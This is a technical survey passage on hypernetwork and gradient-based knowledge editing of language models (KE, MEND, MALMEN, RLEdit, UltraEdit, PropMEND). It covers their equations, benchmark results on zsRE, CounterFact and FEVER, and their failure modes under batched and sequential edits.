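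On question answering, KE's advantage is its specificity of 98.7%, which is higher than that of any fine-tuning baseline. The remaining 1.3% would still amount to about 360 changed answers on the full zsRE validation set. KE's efficacy is lower, since more than one edit in 20 fails, while fine-tuning without a bound almost always succeeds.

The question-answering test was easier than it looks, because KE often only had to promote an answer the model already ranked highly. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* measures this effect with an improved version of KE. The improved editor succeeded on 97.4% of zsRE edits when the target was one of these highly ranked answers, and on 94.5% when it had to replace the model's wrong answers with correct ones.

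KE scored only 84.7% on the harder version, with a specificity of 71.6%. Part of this drop probably comes from training KE on the model's own likely answers and then testing it on correct ones. But ordinary gradient descent with well-chosen settings did better on both measures, at 99.4% and 74.7%. In this test, KE's extra training gave it no advantage in correcting a single mistake, which is what most people would want an editor for.

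De Cao and colleagues found that in BART, KE concentrated its changes on certain matrices, while fine-tuning spread them evenly. KE most heavily changed the query and key matrices in the attention layers, which determine how much information one token position takes from another. These were not simply the matrices with the largest gradients, so the hypernetwork had learned to do more than scale the gradient. Most later editors change MLP layers instead. KE found this pattern by trial and error on two small models, so it is weak evidence about where models in general store facts.

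### Failure on larger models

KE's good results did not carry over to larger models. Mitchell and colleagues trained KE on seven models, using De Cao and colleagues' code with minor changes. On the GPT models, each edit was meant to make the model produce a particular ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They averaged edit success over the edit prompt and its rewordings.

| Model | Parameters | Task | KE's edit success |
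|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | Fact-checking | 95% |
| BART | 139 million | Question answering | 98% |
| distilGPT-2 | 82 million | Text continuation | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | Text continuation | 0% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Text continuation | 1% |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | Question answering | 3% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | Question answering | 4% |

Plain fine-tuning of the same weights reached 55% to 87% on the four large models, so most of these edits were possible. In a separate test on zsRE by Yao and colleagues, KnowledgeEditor's efficacy was similarly low, at 3.0% on T5-XL and 6.6% on GPT-J. Its specificity was 96.4% and 94.2%, but this means little when so few edits take effect.

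KE seems to have failed in two ways. On the T5 models, accuracy on other questions fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is consistent with KE barely changing their behaviour. On GPT-Neo, KE produced almost no successful edits but still raised perplexity on ordinary text by 0.137, not far below the 0.195 for fine-tuning, apparently because its weight changes were large enough to do harm but pointed in the wrong direction.

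Mitchell and colleagues suggest several reasons. KE's hypernetwork works from the text of the edit, so it has to learn a difficult mapping from words to weight changes. It doesn't take the gradient as an input, even though the gradient shows which weights matter most for the new answer. It also produces just one rank-one mask and one rank-one offset per matrix, whether the edit target is one token long or ten. They hypothesise that this last restriction is why KE does badly on text continuation, where the targets contain more information.

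This is only a hypothesis, since they did not test KE with a higher-rank mask. It fits the result for distilGPT-2, which is smaller than BERT, so size can't explain the failure there. Fine-tuning also did badly on that model, with 29%, but ENN's 93% shows that a learned editor can do the task. The hypothesis does not explain the T5 results, because those edits came from the same zsRE data on which KE had succeeded 98% of the time with BART.

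The hypothesis also needs some care, because a rank-one mask does not make the whole update rank one. The gradient is a sum over tokens of products δ_t u_tᵀ. Writing s for softmax(a), the masked gradient is

$$M \odot \sum_t \delta_t u_t^{\top} = \sum_t (c \odot \delta_t)(s \odot u_t)^{\top}.$$

This is still a sum with one product per token, so its rank can be as high as the original gradient's. But c and s are the same for every token. Suppose that, in the Space Needle edit, the gradient from the subject's last token helps the edit generalise, while the gradient from "in" mostly disturbs other prompts about places. KE can't keep the first and drop the second. It can only weaken rows and columns that the second uses more than the first. A longer target adds more tokens, and the same c and s have to suit them all.

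The setup may be part of the cause for the T5 models. The targets were answers that BART found likely, and T5 may have given them much lower probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues also used one learning rate for KE on every model, but adjusted the fine-tuning rate for each model, which they found important. All their editors could change only MLP matrices in the last few blocks, so KE couldn't change the query and key matrices it had tended to change before. That restriction can't be the whole explanation, because it also applied to BART.

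## MEND: transforming the fine-tuning gradient

KnowledgeEditor works out its masks and offsets from the text of an edit, and it fails on models with billions of parameters. MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) starts from the fine-tuning gradient, which already points towards the new answer. It trains a hypernetwork to turn this gradient into one that carries over to rewordings and does less damage elsewhere. The gradient's size makes this difficult, because it has as many entries as the weight matrix. If the matrix has ten million entries, a single hypernetwork layer that takes in the whole gradient and outputs a new one would need about 100 trillion weights.

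### The gradient as pairs of vectors

Mitchell and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the two vectors that make up the gradient. For one token, the gradient is δuᵀ, where u is the vector that enters the matrix and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs, and let u = (3, 1) and δ = (0.5, −0.2). Then

$$\nabla_W L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

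We can check the top-left entry by raising that weight by 0.01. This raises the first output by 0.03, because the first input is 3. The loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first output, so it rises by 0.015, which is 1.5 times the change in the weight.

For a matrix this small, the two vectors are no more compact than the gradient, since both contain four numbers. But the second MLP matrix in a block of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, so its gradient for one token has 10.24 million entries. Two vectors with a total of 8,000 numbers determine them all.

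A 12-token edit gives 12 pairs of vectors, or 96,000 numbers, which is still under 1% of the entries in the GPT-2 XL matrix. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the MLP gradient in the last block has rank one for a one-token target. No later attention layer can carry information between positions, so only the position that predicts the target affects the loss.

Katz and colleagues also interpreted the vectors by translating them into words from the model's vocabulary. At the top of the model, δ is a weighted sum of word embeddings. For the Space Needle edit, where the model gives Seattle a probability of 0.95 and Paris 0.01, δ is roughly 0.95 times the Seattle embedding minus 0.99 times the Paris embedding. A gradient step subtracts δ, so it adds the Paris embedding to the second MLP matrix and removes the Seattle one. This is much like a knowledge neurons edit,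 except that it changes every active unit in proportion to its activation.

In the first MLP matrix, the gradient step adds copies of the input u to some units' keys and subtracts them from others, which changes how those units respond to similar inputs. Katz and colleagues give the example of teaching a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", where the input at this matrix corresponded to the word "team". Prompts about other players probably produce similar inputs, which would explain how a plain gradient step could change their completions to "Paris" too.

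### One edit, step by step

MEND carries out an edit as follows.

1. The model processes the edit prompt and the edit target. MEND records the input vector u_t for every token t at each matrix it will change.
2. An ordinary backward pass on the loss −log p(o\* | x) gives the vector δ_t for every token.
3. A small network takes each pair (u_t, δ_t) and outputs a new pair of the same lengths, (ũ_t, δ̃_t).
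4. MEND multiplies each new pair into a matrix and adds these matrices up over the tokens.
5. It subtracts the sum from the weights, multiplied by a step size α that it learned in training.

For each matrix, the result is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha \sum_t \tilde{\delta}_t \tilde{u}_t^{\top}.$$

The output for some other input u′ then changes by

$$-\alpha \sum_t (\tilde{u}_t^{\top} u')\, \tilde{\delta}_t.$$

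The vectors ũ_t therefore determine how strongly each input is affected, and the vectors δ̃_t determine the direction of the change. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the first entry of u stands for the Space Needle and the second for Seattle landmarks in general. A rewording has the input (3, 0.5) and another landmark has (0, 3). Their dot products with u are 9.5 and 3, so a plain gradient step shifts the layer's output for the other landmark almost a third as much as for the rewording. If the network replaces u with ũ = (3, 0), the dot products become 9 and 0, so the step still changes the output for the rewording but not for the other landmark.

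KE applies the same row and column factors to every token's gradient. MEND transforms each token's pair separately, so it can keep the contribution from the subject's last token and shrink the one from a word like "in".

MEND is fast because an edit takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a little extra computation. In tests reported in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, it made 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, not counting the time to train the hypernetwork, while ROME took 12.3 hours.

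### Inside the network

The network first joins u and δ into one vector z, after normalising each entry by its mean and standard deviation over the training edits. It then computes

$$h = z + \sigma\big(s_1 \odot (U_1 V_1 z + b) + o_1\big),$$
$$g(z) = h + \sigma\big(s_2 \odot U_2 V_2 h + o_2\big),$$

and splits g(z) into ũ and δ̃. Here σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The products U₁V₁ and U₂V₂ take the place of two full weight matrices. For the GPT-2 XL matrix, z has 8,000 entries, so a full matrix would have 64 million weights. With a rank of 1,000, U and V together have 16 million.

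The terms z and h at the front of the two equations are residual connections, which pass the input on unchanged and let the rest of the network learn a correction. Training starts with U₁, U₂, b and the offsets o₁ and o₂ all at zero, so the corrections are zero and g(z) = z. With this identity initialisation, MEND begins as ordinary fine-tuning on normalised vectors and only has to learn how to improve on that.

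Matrices of the same shape share U, V and b, but each has its own scales s and offsets o. In GPT-style models, Mitchell and colleagues edit the MLP layers of the last three blocks. These layers have six matrices but only two shapes, so two networks are enough.

### Training on rewordings and unrelated prompts

Each training step makes a practice edit and then tests the edited model on two other prompts. One is a rewording x̂ of the edit prompt, and the other is an unrelated prompt x′. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the edited ones, the loss is

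$$-c_e \log p_{\theta'}(o^{*} \mid \hat{x}) \; + \; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025), a later extension of MEND, gives 0.1 as the typical value of c_e. With this weight, even small side effects matter. If the edited model gives the target a probability of 0.5 on the rewording, the first term is 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.069. If the edit changes the probabilities of the two possible answers to the unrelated prompt from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the second term is about 0.037, more than half as much.

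Training updates only the hypernetwork and the step sizes, not the model's weights. Unlike with Editable Neural Networks, it needs no second derivatives, because u and δ are fixed inputs to the hypernetwork. Training fits on a single GPU and takes less than a day, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

Like KE, MEND can learn a first step that protects other answers, but it learns to protect only answers to the kind of prompt that appears as x′. For the T5 models, the edits come from zsRE and the unrelated prompts from Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into Google. The two datasets differ in style as well as subject, so the editor may partly learn to distinguish one from the other. The code Mitchell published with the paper uses Natural Questions by default, and its example settings for five simultaneous edits include only one unrelated prompt per batch.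 Random prompts also give MEND little training in keeping closely related answers unchanged.

### Comparison with fine-tuning

Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with plain fine-tuning and FT+KL on the seven models they had used to test KE. The table gives edit success, which counts rewordings as well as edit prompts. For text continuation, the number in brackets is the rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

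| Model and task | Fine-tuning | FT+KL | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilGPT-2, text continuation | 29% (0.938) | 17% (0.059) | 86% (0.225) |
| GPT-Neo, text continuation | 55% (0.195) | 40% (0.026) | 81% (0.057) |
| GPT-J, text continuation | 80% (0.125) | 36% (0.109) | 88% (0.031) |
| BERT, fact-checking | 76% | 64% | over 99% |
| BART, question answering | 96% | 89% | 98% |
| T5-XL, question answering | 58% | 55% | 88% |
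| T5-XXL, question answering | 87% | 85% | 89% |

MEND has the highest edit success of the three methods on every model, with the same settings throughout, but the size of its advantage varies a lot. On GPT-J, it also does about a quarter as much damage as fine-tuning. On T5-XXL, fine-tuning is only two points behind MEND and lowers accuracy on other questions by less than 0.1 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues' own results for T5-XXL therefore don't support their conclusion that only MEND successfully edits the largest public models in the GPT and T5 families.

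Low damage on the T5 models is hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these models were not fully trained to answer questions, so an edit may also give them a little extra training on the task. Improvements from that training could mask some of the damage the edit does to other answers.

Fine-tuning is also at a disadvantage because it stops as soon as the target is the most likely answer to the edit prompt, while MEND trains directly on rewordings. Some of the gap in edit success may therefore come from the stopping rule. Training the baseline for a few more steps would show how much.

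The GPT experiments barely test fact editing. The ten-token targets are text generated by distilGPT-2, and the "rewordings" are the same Wikipedia passage with up to the first half removed. An edited GPT-J can therefore score well by producing the ten tokens after the shortened passage, without having to recognise a fact in different words.

### What a KL penalty does for fine-tuning

The KL penalty lowers edit success on all seven models, by between 2 and 44 percentage points. On GPT-Neo it also removes most of the damage, leaving less than MEND does. On GPT-J, edit success falls by more than half and perplexity hardly improves.

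*Transformer-Patcher* (2023) tests the penalty in sequential editing by correcting actual mistakes made by BERT and BART, one after another. These percentages are for fine-tuning all layers. The last column compares the final model's performance on test data with the original model's.

| Model | KL penalty | Generalisation | Earlier edits still in place | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 74 | 83 | 99.4 |
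| BERT | yes | 71 | 49 | 101.1 |
| BART | no | 68 | 43 | 91.0 |
| BART | yes | 68 | 39 | 92.5 |

Efficacy was 100% in every case. The penalty helped slightly with ordinary performance, but it made the models forget more of the earlier edits. In a longer run on BART with 2,821 edits, the penalised version kept 97% of its test performance but only 14% of the edits, so measuring test performance alone would have missed the forgetting.

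The penalty works much better when it applies to the edit prompt. Because an edit has to change the model's output there, *KLOD* leaves the edit target out of the comparison. Suppose the target is Paris, and the model gives Seattle 90%, Portland 5% and Paris 5%. Without Paris, Seattle has about 95% of the remaining probability and Portland about 5%. If the edit raises Paris to 85% and lowers Seattle to 14.2% and Portland to 0.8%, those shares stay the same and the penalty is zero. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

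*KLOD* trains one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 3,000 CounterFact edits. Efficacy was above 99% in all of the following versions.

| KL penalties | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 47.4 | 44.8 |
| Only on the alternatives to the target | 52.1 | 41.3 |
| Only on earlier positions | 52.7 | 9.2 |
| Neither | 61.7 | 2.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the penalty on the alternatives. Specificity fell from 41.3 to 32.9 when *KLOD* replaced this penalty with an ordinary KL penalty that included the target, and also removed the penalty on earlier positions.

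The penalties also reduce generalisation, but there is good evidence that they do not simply make the edits weaker. These versions stop raising the target's probability once it reaches 85%. With both penalties and a threshold close to 100%, generalisation rises to 62.4, slightly above the version without penalties, and specificity is still 19.5.

Plain fine-tuning can raise the probability of Paris either by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other answers, especially Seattle's. Lowering Seattle's score is likely to harm the model's answers about other landmarks in Seattle. The penalty discourages this because lowering Seattle's score more than Portland's would change their relative probabilities. This probably explains why the penalty matters so much on CounterFact. Even so, a specificity of 44.8 means that more than half of the model's other answers in the test changed.

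### Many edits in one update

MEND computes a separate weight change for each edit in a batch, then adds the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues compared MEND with Editable Neural Networks (ENN) on batched edits, using BART on zsRE. They trained and tested each editor at the same batch size.

| Edits in the batch | MEND's edit success | ENN's edit success | Fall in accuracy with MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
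| 1 | 98% | 99% | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 0.5 points |
| 25 | 89% | 35% | 1.1 points |
| 75 | 78% | 16% | 1.1 points |
| 125 | 67% | 11% | 1.2 points |

The text of the published paper instead reports 96% edit success and an accuracy loss of less than 1% for 25 edits. The table's figures fit the decline from 97% to 78% better, and that sentence may be left over from an earlier draft.

Adding the changes together makes the edits interfere. With 125 edits, the other 124 also shift the output for any one edit's prompt, each in proportion to the overlap between its ũ vectors and that prompt's input. Each shift may be small, but MEND computes each edit without information about the others, so it can't cancel the shifts out. It can only learn to keep overlaps small in general.

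Training on the right batch size therefore matters. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), a follow-up with the same lead author, trained MEND on batches of one or ten edits for T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. Both versions failed almost completely with 75 edits at once. BART had still reached 78% with an editor trained on batches of 75.

Making the edits one after another is even harder. In *Transformer-Patcher*, MEND succeeded on only 4% of edits made this way to BERT and 41% to BART. Like KE, MEND learned to edit only the original weights, and every edit moves the model further from them.

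### Which parts of MEND matter

Mitchell and colleagues removed or changed parts of MEND one at a time and tested each version on two small models. The middle column gives the rise in perplexity on ordinary text.

| Version | distilGPT-2, edit success | distilGPT-2, damage | BART, edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MEND | 86% | 0.225 | over 99% |
| A separate network for each matrix | 86% | 0.195 | over 99% |
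| No input normalisation | 2% | 0.370 | 97% |
| No identity initialisation | 27% | 0.898 | 94% |
| Transforms only u | 63% | 0.559 | 98% |
| Transforms only δ | 80% | 0.445 | 99% |
| Transforms only the shorter vector | 80% | 0.593 | 98% |

Without normalisation, edit success on text continuation drops to 2%, while BART is hardly affected. This may be because the entries of u and δ, and the gradients of different edits, can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a network without normalisation may respond almost entirely to the largest numbers. The problem may be worse for ten-token continuations that have very low probability under the model than for short answers that are already plausible under it. Leaving out either normalisation or identity initialisation also made training take ten times as long.

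Sharing networks between matrices has almost no downside. Transforming both vectors takes more computation than transforming one, but on distilGPT-2 it halves the damage, so it is worth transforming both where memory allows. In very large models, u and δ might have 100,000 entries between them, with about 10,000 in the shorter one. A full weight matrix for the joined vector would then have 10 billion entries, compared with 100 million for the shorter vector alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest transforming only the shorter vector in models with over 100 billion parameters, but they didn't test this on any model near that size.

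In large models, MEND worked consistently better when it edited MLP matrices than when it edited attention matrices. KE had made its largest changes to attention matrices in BART, so the matrices a hypernetwork changes most in a small model are a poor guide to which edits work in a large one.

### Edits that spread too far

An example from Mitchell and colleagues shows the weakness of random unrelated prompts. They edited a model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as the president of Mexico. When they asked for the vice president, the edited model gave his name again. Mexico has no vice president, and the original model had made up a different name. Mitchell and colleagues say that the unrelated examples in training were not challenging enough to prevent such errors, and suggest using harder examples or a different loss.

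The follow-up paper tested editors on harder examples. The ordinary zsRE test uses the usual rewordings and random unrelated questions. The hard version adds questions that the edit answers indirectly. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK's prime minister, for example, the model has to say where he is prime minister, or whether Theresa May holds the office. The hard version's unrelated questions are similar in meaning to the edit prompt. Each test applies ten edits at once to T5-large. "Answers changed" is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model disagrees with the original.

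| Editor | Ordinary: edit success | Ordinary: answers changed | Hard: edit success | Hard: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.4% | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| ENN | 78.6% | 35.4% | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| MEND | 82.3% | 18.7% | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| Lookup | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |

Even on ordinary questions, ten MEND edits changed almost one unrelated answer in five. The accuracy losses on BART were only about one percentage point, but those results come from a different model and a different measure. Accuracy doesn't fall when one wrong answer replaces another.

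The lookup method stores the average hidden state of each edit prompt and returns the stored answer whenever a new question's hidden state is close enough, without editing the model. It beats MEND on all four measures, even though MEND needs a trained hypernetwork. In the original MEND paper, a similar method also did well on zsRE and FEVER but generally failed on text continuation. A test that lookup can pass by matching similar questions can't show that an editor has changed the model's knowledge.

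Harder training examples might not solve the problem. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* draws its training and test examples the same way, so MEND presumably trained on the hard questions too, and it still changed a quarter of the unrelated answers. The paper suggests that gradients may not carry enough information to determine which questions an edit should affect, particularly when the questions are related to the edit but distant from it. For example, the gradient for the Mexican president comes from a single prompt and its answer, and nothing in that prompt indicates whether the same name would also be right for a different office.

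## Hypernetworks for many edits and implied facts

MEND works best for a single edit to an unmodified model, tested on rewordings of the same fact. But people who maintain a model may have thousands of corrections, some arriving long after others, and they want answers that take the new facts into account. Later hypernetwork editors still transform the fine-tuning gradient, but they change how edits combine or what the hypernetwork trains on.

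### Combining edits by least squares

MEND adds up the weight changes for all the edits in a batch, so the edits interfere and can cancel. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and a positive output favours "Paris" while a negative one favours "Seattle". One edit changes the Space Needle's location to Paris, and another changes the Eiffel Tower's to Seattle. Both prompts are about a tower's location, so their input vectors, u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.8, 0.6), are similar, with a dot product of 0.8.

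The first edit should change the output for u₁ by +1, and the weight change S₁ = (1, 0) does this. The second should change the output for u₂ by −1, and S₂ = (−0.8, −0.6) does this. Their sum, (0.2, −0.6), changes the two outputs by only +0.2 and −0.2, because each edit cancels 80% of the other's effect. If both edits had favoured Paris, the sum would have changed each output by 1.8, almost twice as much as intended.

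Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023), in *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning*, introduce an editor called MALMEN that keeps MEND's hypernetwork but replaces the sum. For each token j, MALMEN computes d_j = S_j u_j, the change in output that the hypernetwork's weight change would produce for that token alone. It then looks for one weight change S that comes close to producing all of these:

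$$\min_S \; \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda \|S\|^2, \qquad S^{*} = D U^{\top} (U U^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The columns of U are the inputs u_j, and the columns of D are the wanted changes d_j. The two towers give these results:

| Method | Weight change | Space Needle | Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Least squares, λ = 0 | (1, −3) | +1 | −1 |
| Least squares, λ = 0.1 | (0.67, −2) | +0.67 | −0.67 |

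With λ = 0, the weight change has exactly the intended effect for both edits, but it is five times as large as the sum. Separating two similar inputs takes a large change in the direction in which they differ, and this may affect the model's outputs on other prompts. A larger λ makes the change smaller but the edits weaker. MALMEN learns a λ for each layer during training.

The λ term is also necessary for the calculation to work. The second MLP matrix in BERT has 3,072 inputs, so without the term, 512 edits with one token each can't determine a unique solution. When Tan and colleagues removed it, training on BERT stopped with an error, and GPT-2's scores fell to zero.

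Training on thousands of edits would take too much memory with MEND, because it stores the hypernetwork's intermediate results for every token at once. MALMEN avoids this by splitting the backward pass in two. It first computes the gradient for the edited matrices, whose size doesn't depend on the number of edits, and then passes it back through the hypernetwork in small batches. This produces the same gradient as a single backward pass would.

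To test the least-squares step on its own, Tan and colleagues made 512 edits at once with and without it.

| Model and test | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, FEVER | Sum | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| BERT, FEVER | Least squares | 93.0 | 85.8 | 89.5 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), zsRE | Sum | 52.2 | 50.7 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), zsRE | Least squares | 99.7 | 96.1 | 16.5 |

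This is strong evidence that cancellation was a large part of MEND's problem. The mismatch between the intended and actual output changes was also about a thousand times smaller with least squares.

After 8,192 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MALMEN scored 99.7 for efficacy, 92.8 for generalisation and 25.1 for specificity. The specificity score counts correct answers, and unedited GPT-J scored only 27.3 on similar questions in *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The edit targets were true answers, as in Meng and colleagues' version of zsRE.

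On GPT-J, MALMEN could make over a hundred times as many edits as MEND with similar scores, even though Tan and colleagues trained and tuned MEND for simultaneous edits. MALMEN took 12.25 hours, including training, to make 16,384 edits, compared with 33.75 hours for MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once.

*Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises MALMEN's way of combining changes as noisy. It trains a hypernetwork directly on the changes the hypernetwork should make to a layer's output.

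### When the model has already changed

MALMEN, like KE and MEND, trains on the model's original weights. After an edit, the model's hidden states and gradients no longer quite match those from training, so the next edit may be less accurate. That edit also moves the model further from its original weights.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the hypernetwork periodically. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*, tried this on 8,000 zsRE edits in 400 batches of 20. They retrained MEND and MALMEN after every three batches and compared them with their own editor, RLEdit. The table gives efficacy in percent.

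| Editor | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND, retrained | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN | 9.9 | 46.6 | 0.0 |
| MALMEN, retrained | 12.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| RLEdit | 89.4 | 84.4 | 71.1 |

In Gu and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama 3 scores about 37 on such questions, higher than most of these edited models. But the mismatch doesn't always make editing fail. On 8,000 FEVER edits to Gemma 2, MALMEN reached 94.6% without any retraining, about the same as RLEdit.

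Retraining helps surprisingly little, which suggests that outdated gradients are only part of the problem. A retrained editor is trained on recent weights, but its loss still covers only the next batch, so it isn't trained to preserve earlier edits or keep the model easy to edit. Retraining may also come too late if the first few batches have already damaged the model.

RLEdit instead trains its hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act in an environment that its own actions change. The hypernetwork is the agent and the language model is the environment. The state consists of the current weights and the next fact, and the action is a weight change. After step t, the reward is

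$$r_t = -\sum_{i=t-k}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i} \big( L_{\text{edit},i} + \lambda L_{\text{loc},i} \big) - \eta \, \|\Delta_t\|^2.$$

Here L_edit,i and L_loc,i are MEND's rewording loss and KL term for edit i. The last term penalises large weight changes. Li and colleagues set k = 10 and μ = 0.95, so an edit from ten steps ago counts about 60% as much as the current one. Training adds up the rewards over the whole sequence before it updates the hypernetwork. The KL term always compares against the original model, so small side effects lower the reward if they build up from step to step.

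RLEdit trains its hypernetwork by backpropagating the total reward to it, so it is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. Reinforcement learning usually has to find good actions by trial, because it can't compute how the reward depends on them. RLEdit's training is close to MEND's, except that the model keeps each practice edit while the next one is made.

Nearly all of the method's performance depends on the sequence training. When Li and colleagues removed it, efficacy on 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 fell from 88.7% to 0.6%. Removing the terms for earlier edits left efficacy at 88.6% and reduced generalisation by less than 3 points. Removing the penalty on large changes made even less difference.

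RLEdit still scores well after long sequences of edits. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, it scored 91.4 for efficacy, 89.9 for generalisation and 42.0 for specificity. It is also faster than AlphaEdit, a method related to ROME that tries to avoid weight changes that affect stored facts. RLEdit takes about 0.2 seconds per edit, including training, while AlphaEdit takes about 6 seconds.

RLEdit's results on CounterFact are much weaker. After 10,000 edits, RLEdit scored 80.7, 62.3 and 45.2 on the three measures, and AlphaEdit scored 80.2, 75.3 and 52.8. Choosing randomly between CounterFact's two answers would score about 50 on each measure, so RLEdit's specificity of 45.2 is below chance. MEND scored between 49 and 51 on all three measures after 2,000 edits, as expected from a model that no longer works.

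The edits in these sequences also come in batches, usually of 20 or 100. Li and colleagues found that training became unstable and often failed to converge when they split the edits into very many small batches. Someone who corrects mistakes one at a time, as users report them, may not get the same results.

### Doing without a trained editor

Gu and colleagues' editor, UltraEdit, has no hypernetwork to train. For each edit, it takes the input h to a weight matrix at the answer's position and the gradient v with respect to the output. It joins the two vectors and normalises every entry by its mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. With h̃ and ṽ for the normalised vectors, the wanted change in output is

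$$d = -\eta \, \|\tilde{h}\|^2 \, \tilde{v}.$$

UltraEdit then combines the edits in a batch with the same least-squares formula as MALMEN, with λ fixed at 1. The method is close to MALMEN with a hypernetwork that only normalises its inputs. A MEND hypernetwork does only this when its training starts, so UltraEdit is almost a test of how much the training adds.

The normalisation keeps up with the model as it changes. If N edits have gone before and a new batch of n has the mean z̄, the running mean μ becomes

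$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \frac{n}{N+n} (\bar{z} - \mu).$$

Suppose an entry has averaged 2.0 so far, and its average over the next 100 edits is 3.0. The running mean rises to 2.5 if there were 100 earlier edits, but only to about 2.01 if there were 10,000, so the method adapts more slowly as edits accumulate.

On 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3, UltraEdit scored 90.1 for efficacy, 87.4 for generalisation and 49.5 for specificity. RLEdit, which unlike UltraEdit trains a hypernetwork on thousands of examples, scored 91.3, 89.7 and 41.9. It was one or two points better on the edits but nearly eight points worse on other questions. On Mistral, UltraEdit scored higher on all three measures.

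Gu and colleagues also varied the normalisation. The table shows averages over GPT-J, Mistral and Llama 3, with the unedited models in the last row.

| Normalisation | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated with every batch | 84.47 | 80.19 | 41.31 |
| Frozen | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| None | 36.15 | 35.25 | 38.14 |
| Unedited models | 36.15 | 35.27 | 38.11 |

They take the low scores without normalisation as evidence of its importance for long sequences. But those scores are almost identical to the unedited models', so the edits apparently had no effect. This is probably because η, which they set to one millionth, is far too small for raw gradients, and a larger value might have worked.

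The frozen version is more informative because its edits did take effect and destroyed the model. MEND's normalisation doesn't change after training either, which may partly explain why it collapses over long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) analyses the running normalisation mathematically. Its conclusions still hold if the normalised gradients pass through a small hypernetwork like RLEdit's, so the two editors may be stable for the same reason.

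Gu and colleagues built a dataset of over two million edits from Wikidata facts and applied them all to Llama 3. The edited model scored 83.5 for efficacy, 79.1 for generalisation and 78.1 for specificity. The specificity score measures whether the model answers unrelated questions correctly, not whether its answers stayed the same. On a sample of 20,000 edits, the unedited model scored 27.2 on these questions and the edited one scored 68.7, so at least 41% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right.

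Correcting wrong answers to unrelated questions may be welcome, but it shows that the edits reached well beyond their own facts. The unrelated questions probably resemble the edits too closely. For example, the dataset asks for the profession of many little-known people, and an edit that teaches the model to answer "politician" will help with some of the other people.

The scores also depend heavily on how the answers are graded. When another language model graded the answers on zsRE, UltraEdit's efficacy fell from 90.1 to 52.9 on Llama 3 and from 85.3 to 24.5 on Mistral. RLEdit's fell to 47.1 and 7.8, respectively. AlphaEdit scored 58.5 on Llama 3, higher than both, although it was well behind them by the usual scoring.

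### Training an editor on what follows from a fact

An editor can pass all these tests by repeating an answer, and MEND and MALMEN are trained to do nothing more with the new fact. After an edit about the capital of France, MALMEN can't reliably answer which country Paris is the capital of, although Tan and colleagues define such reversed questions as equivalent to the original.

PropMEND changes both losses in MEND's training. The inner loss supplies the gradient that the hypernetwork transforms. MEND uses the loss on the answer to a question, −log p(y | x). Liu and colleagues replace it with the loss on every token of a text f that states the fact, −log p(f), so an edit no longer has to be a question with an answer.

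The outer loss judges the edited model. MEND uses a rewording of the edit prompt, while PropMEND uses P questions whose answers follow from the fact:

$$L_{\text{e}} = -\frac{1}{P} \sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\theta'}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

If the text states that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, one question might be when the UK's prime minister was born. The text doesn't contain the answer, 1962, so the edited model has to combine the new fact with something it had already learned. The KL penalty on unrelated prompts is unchanged.

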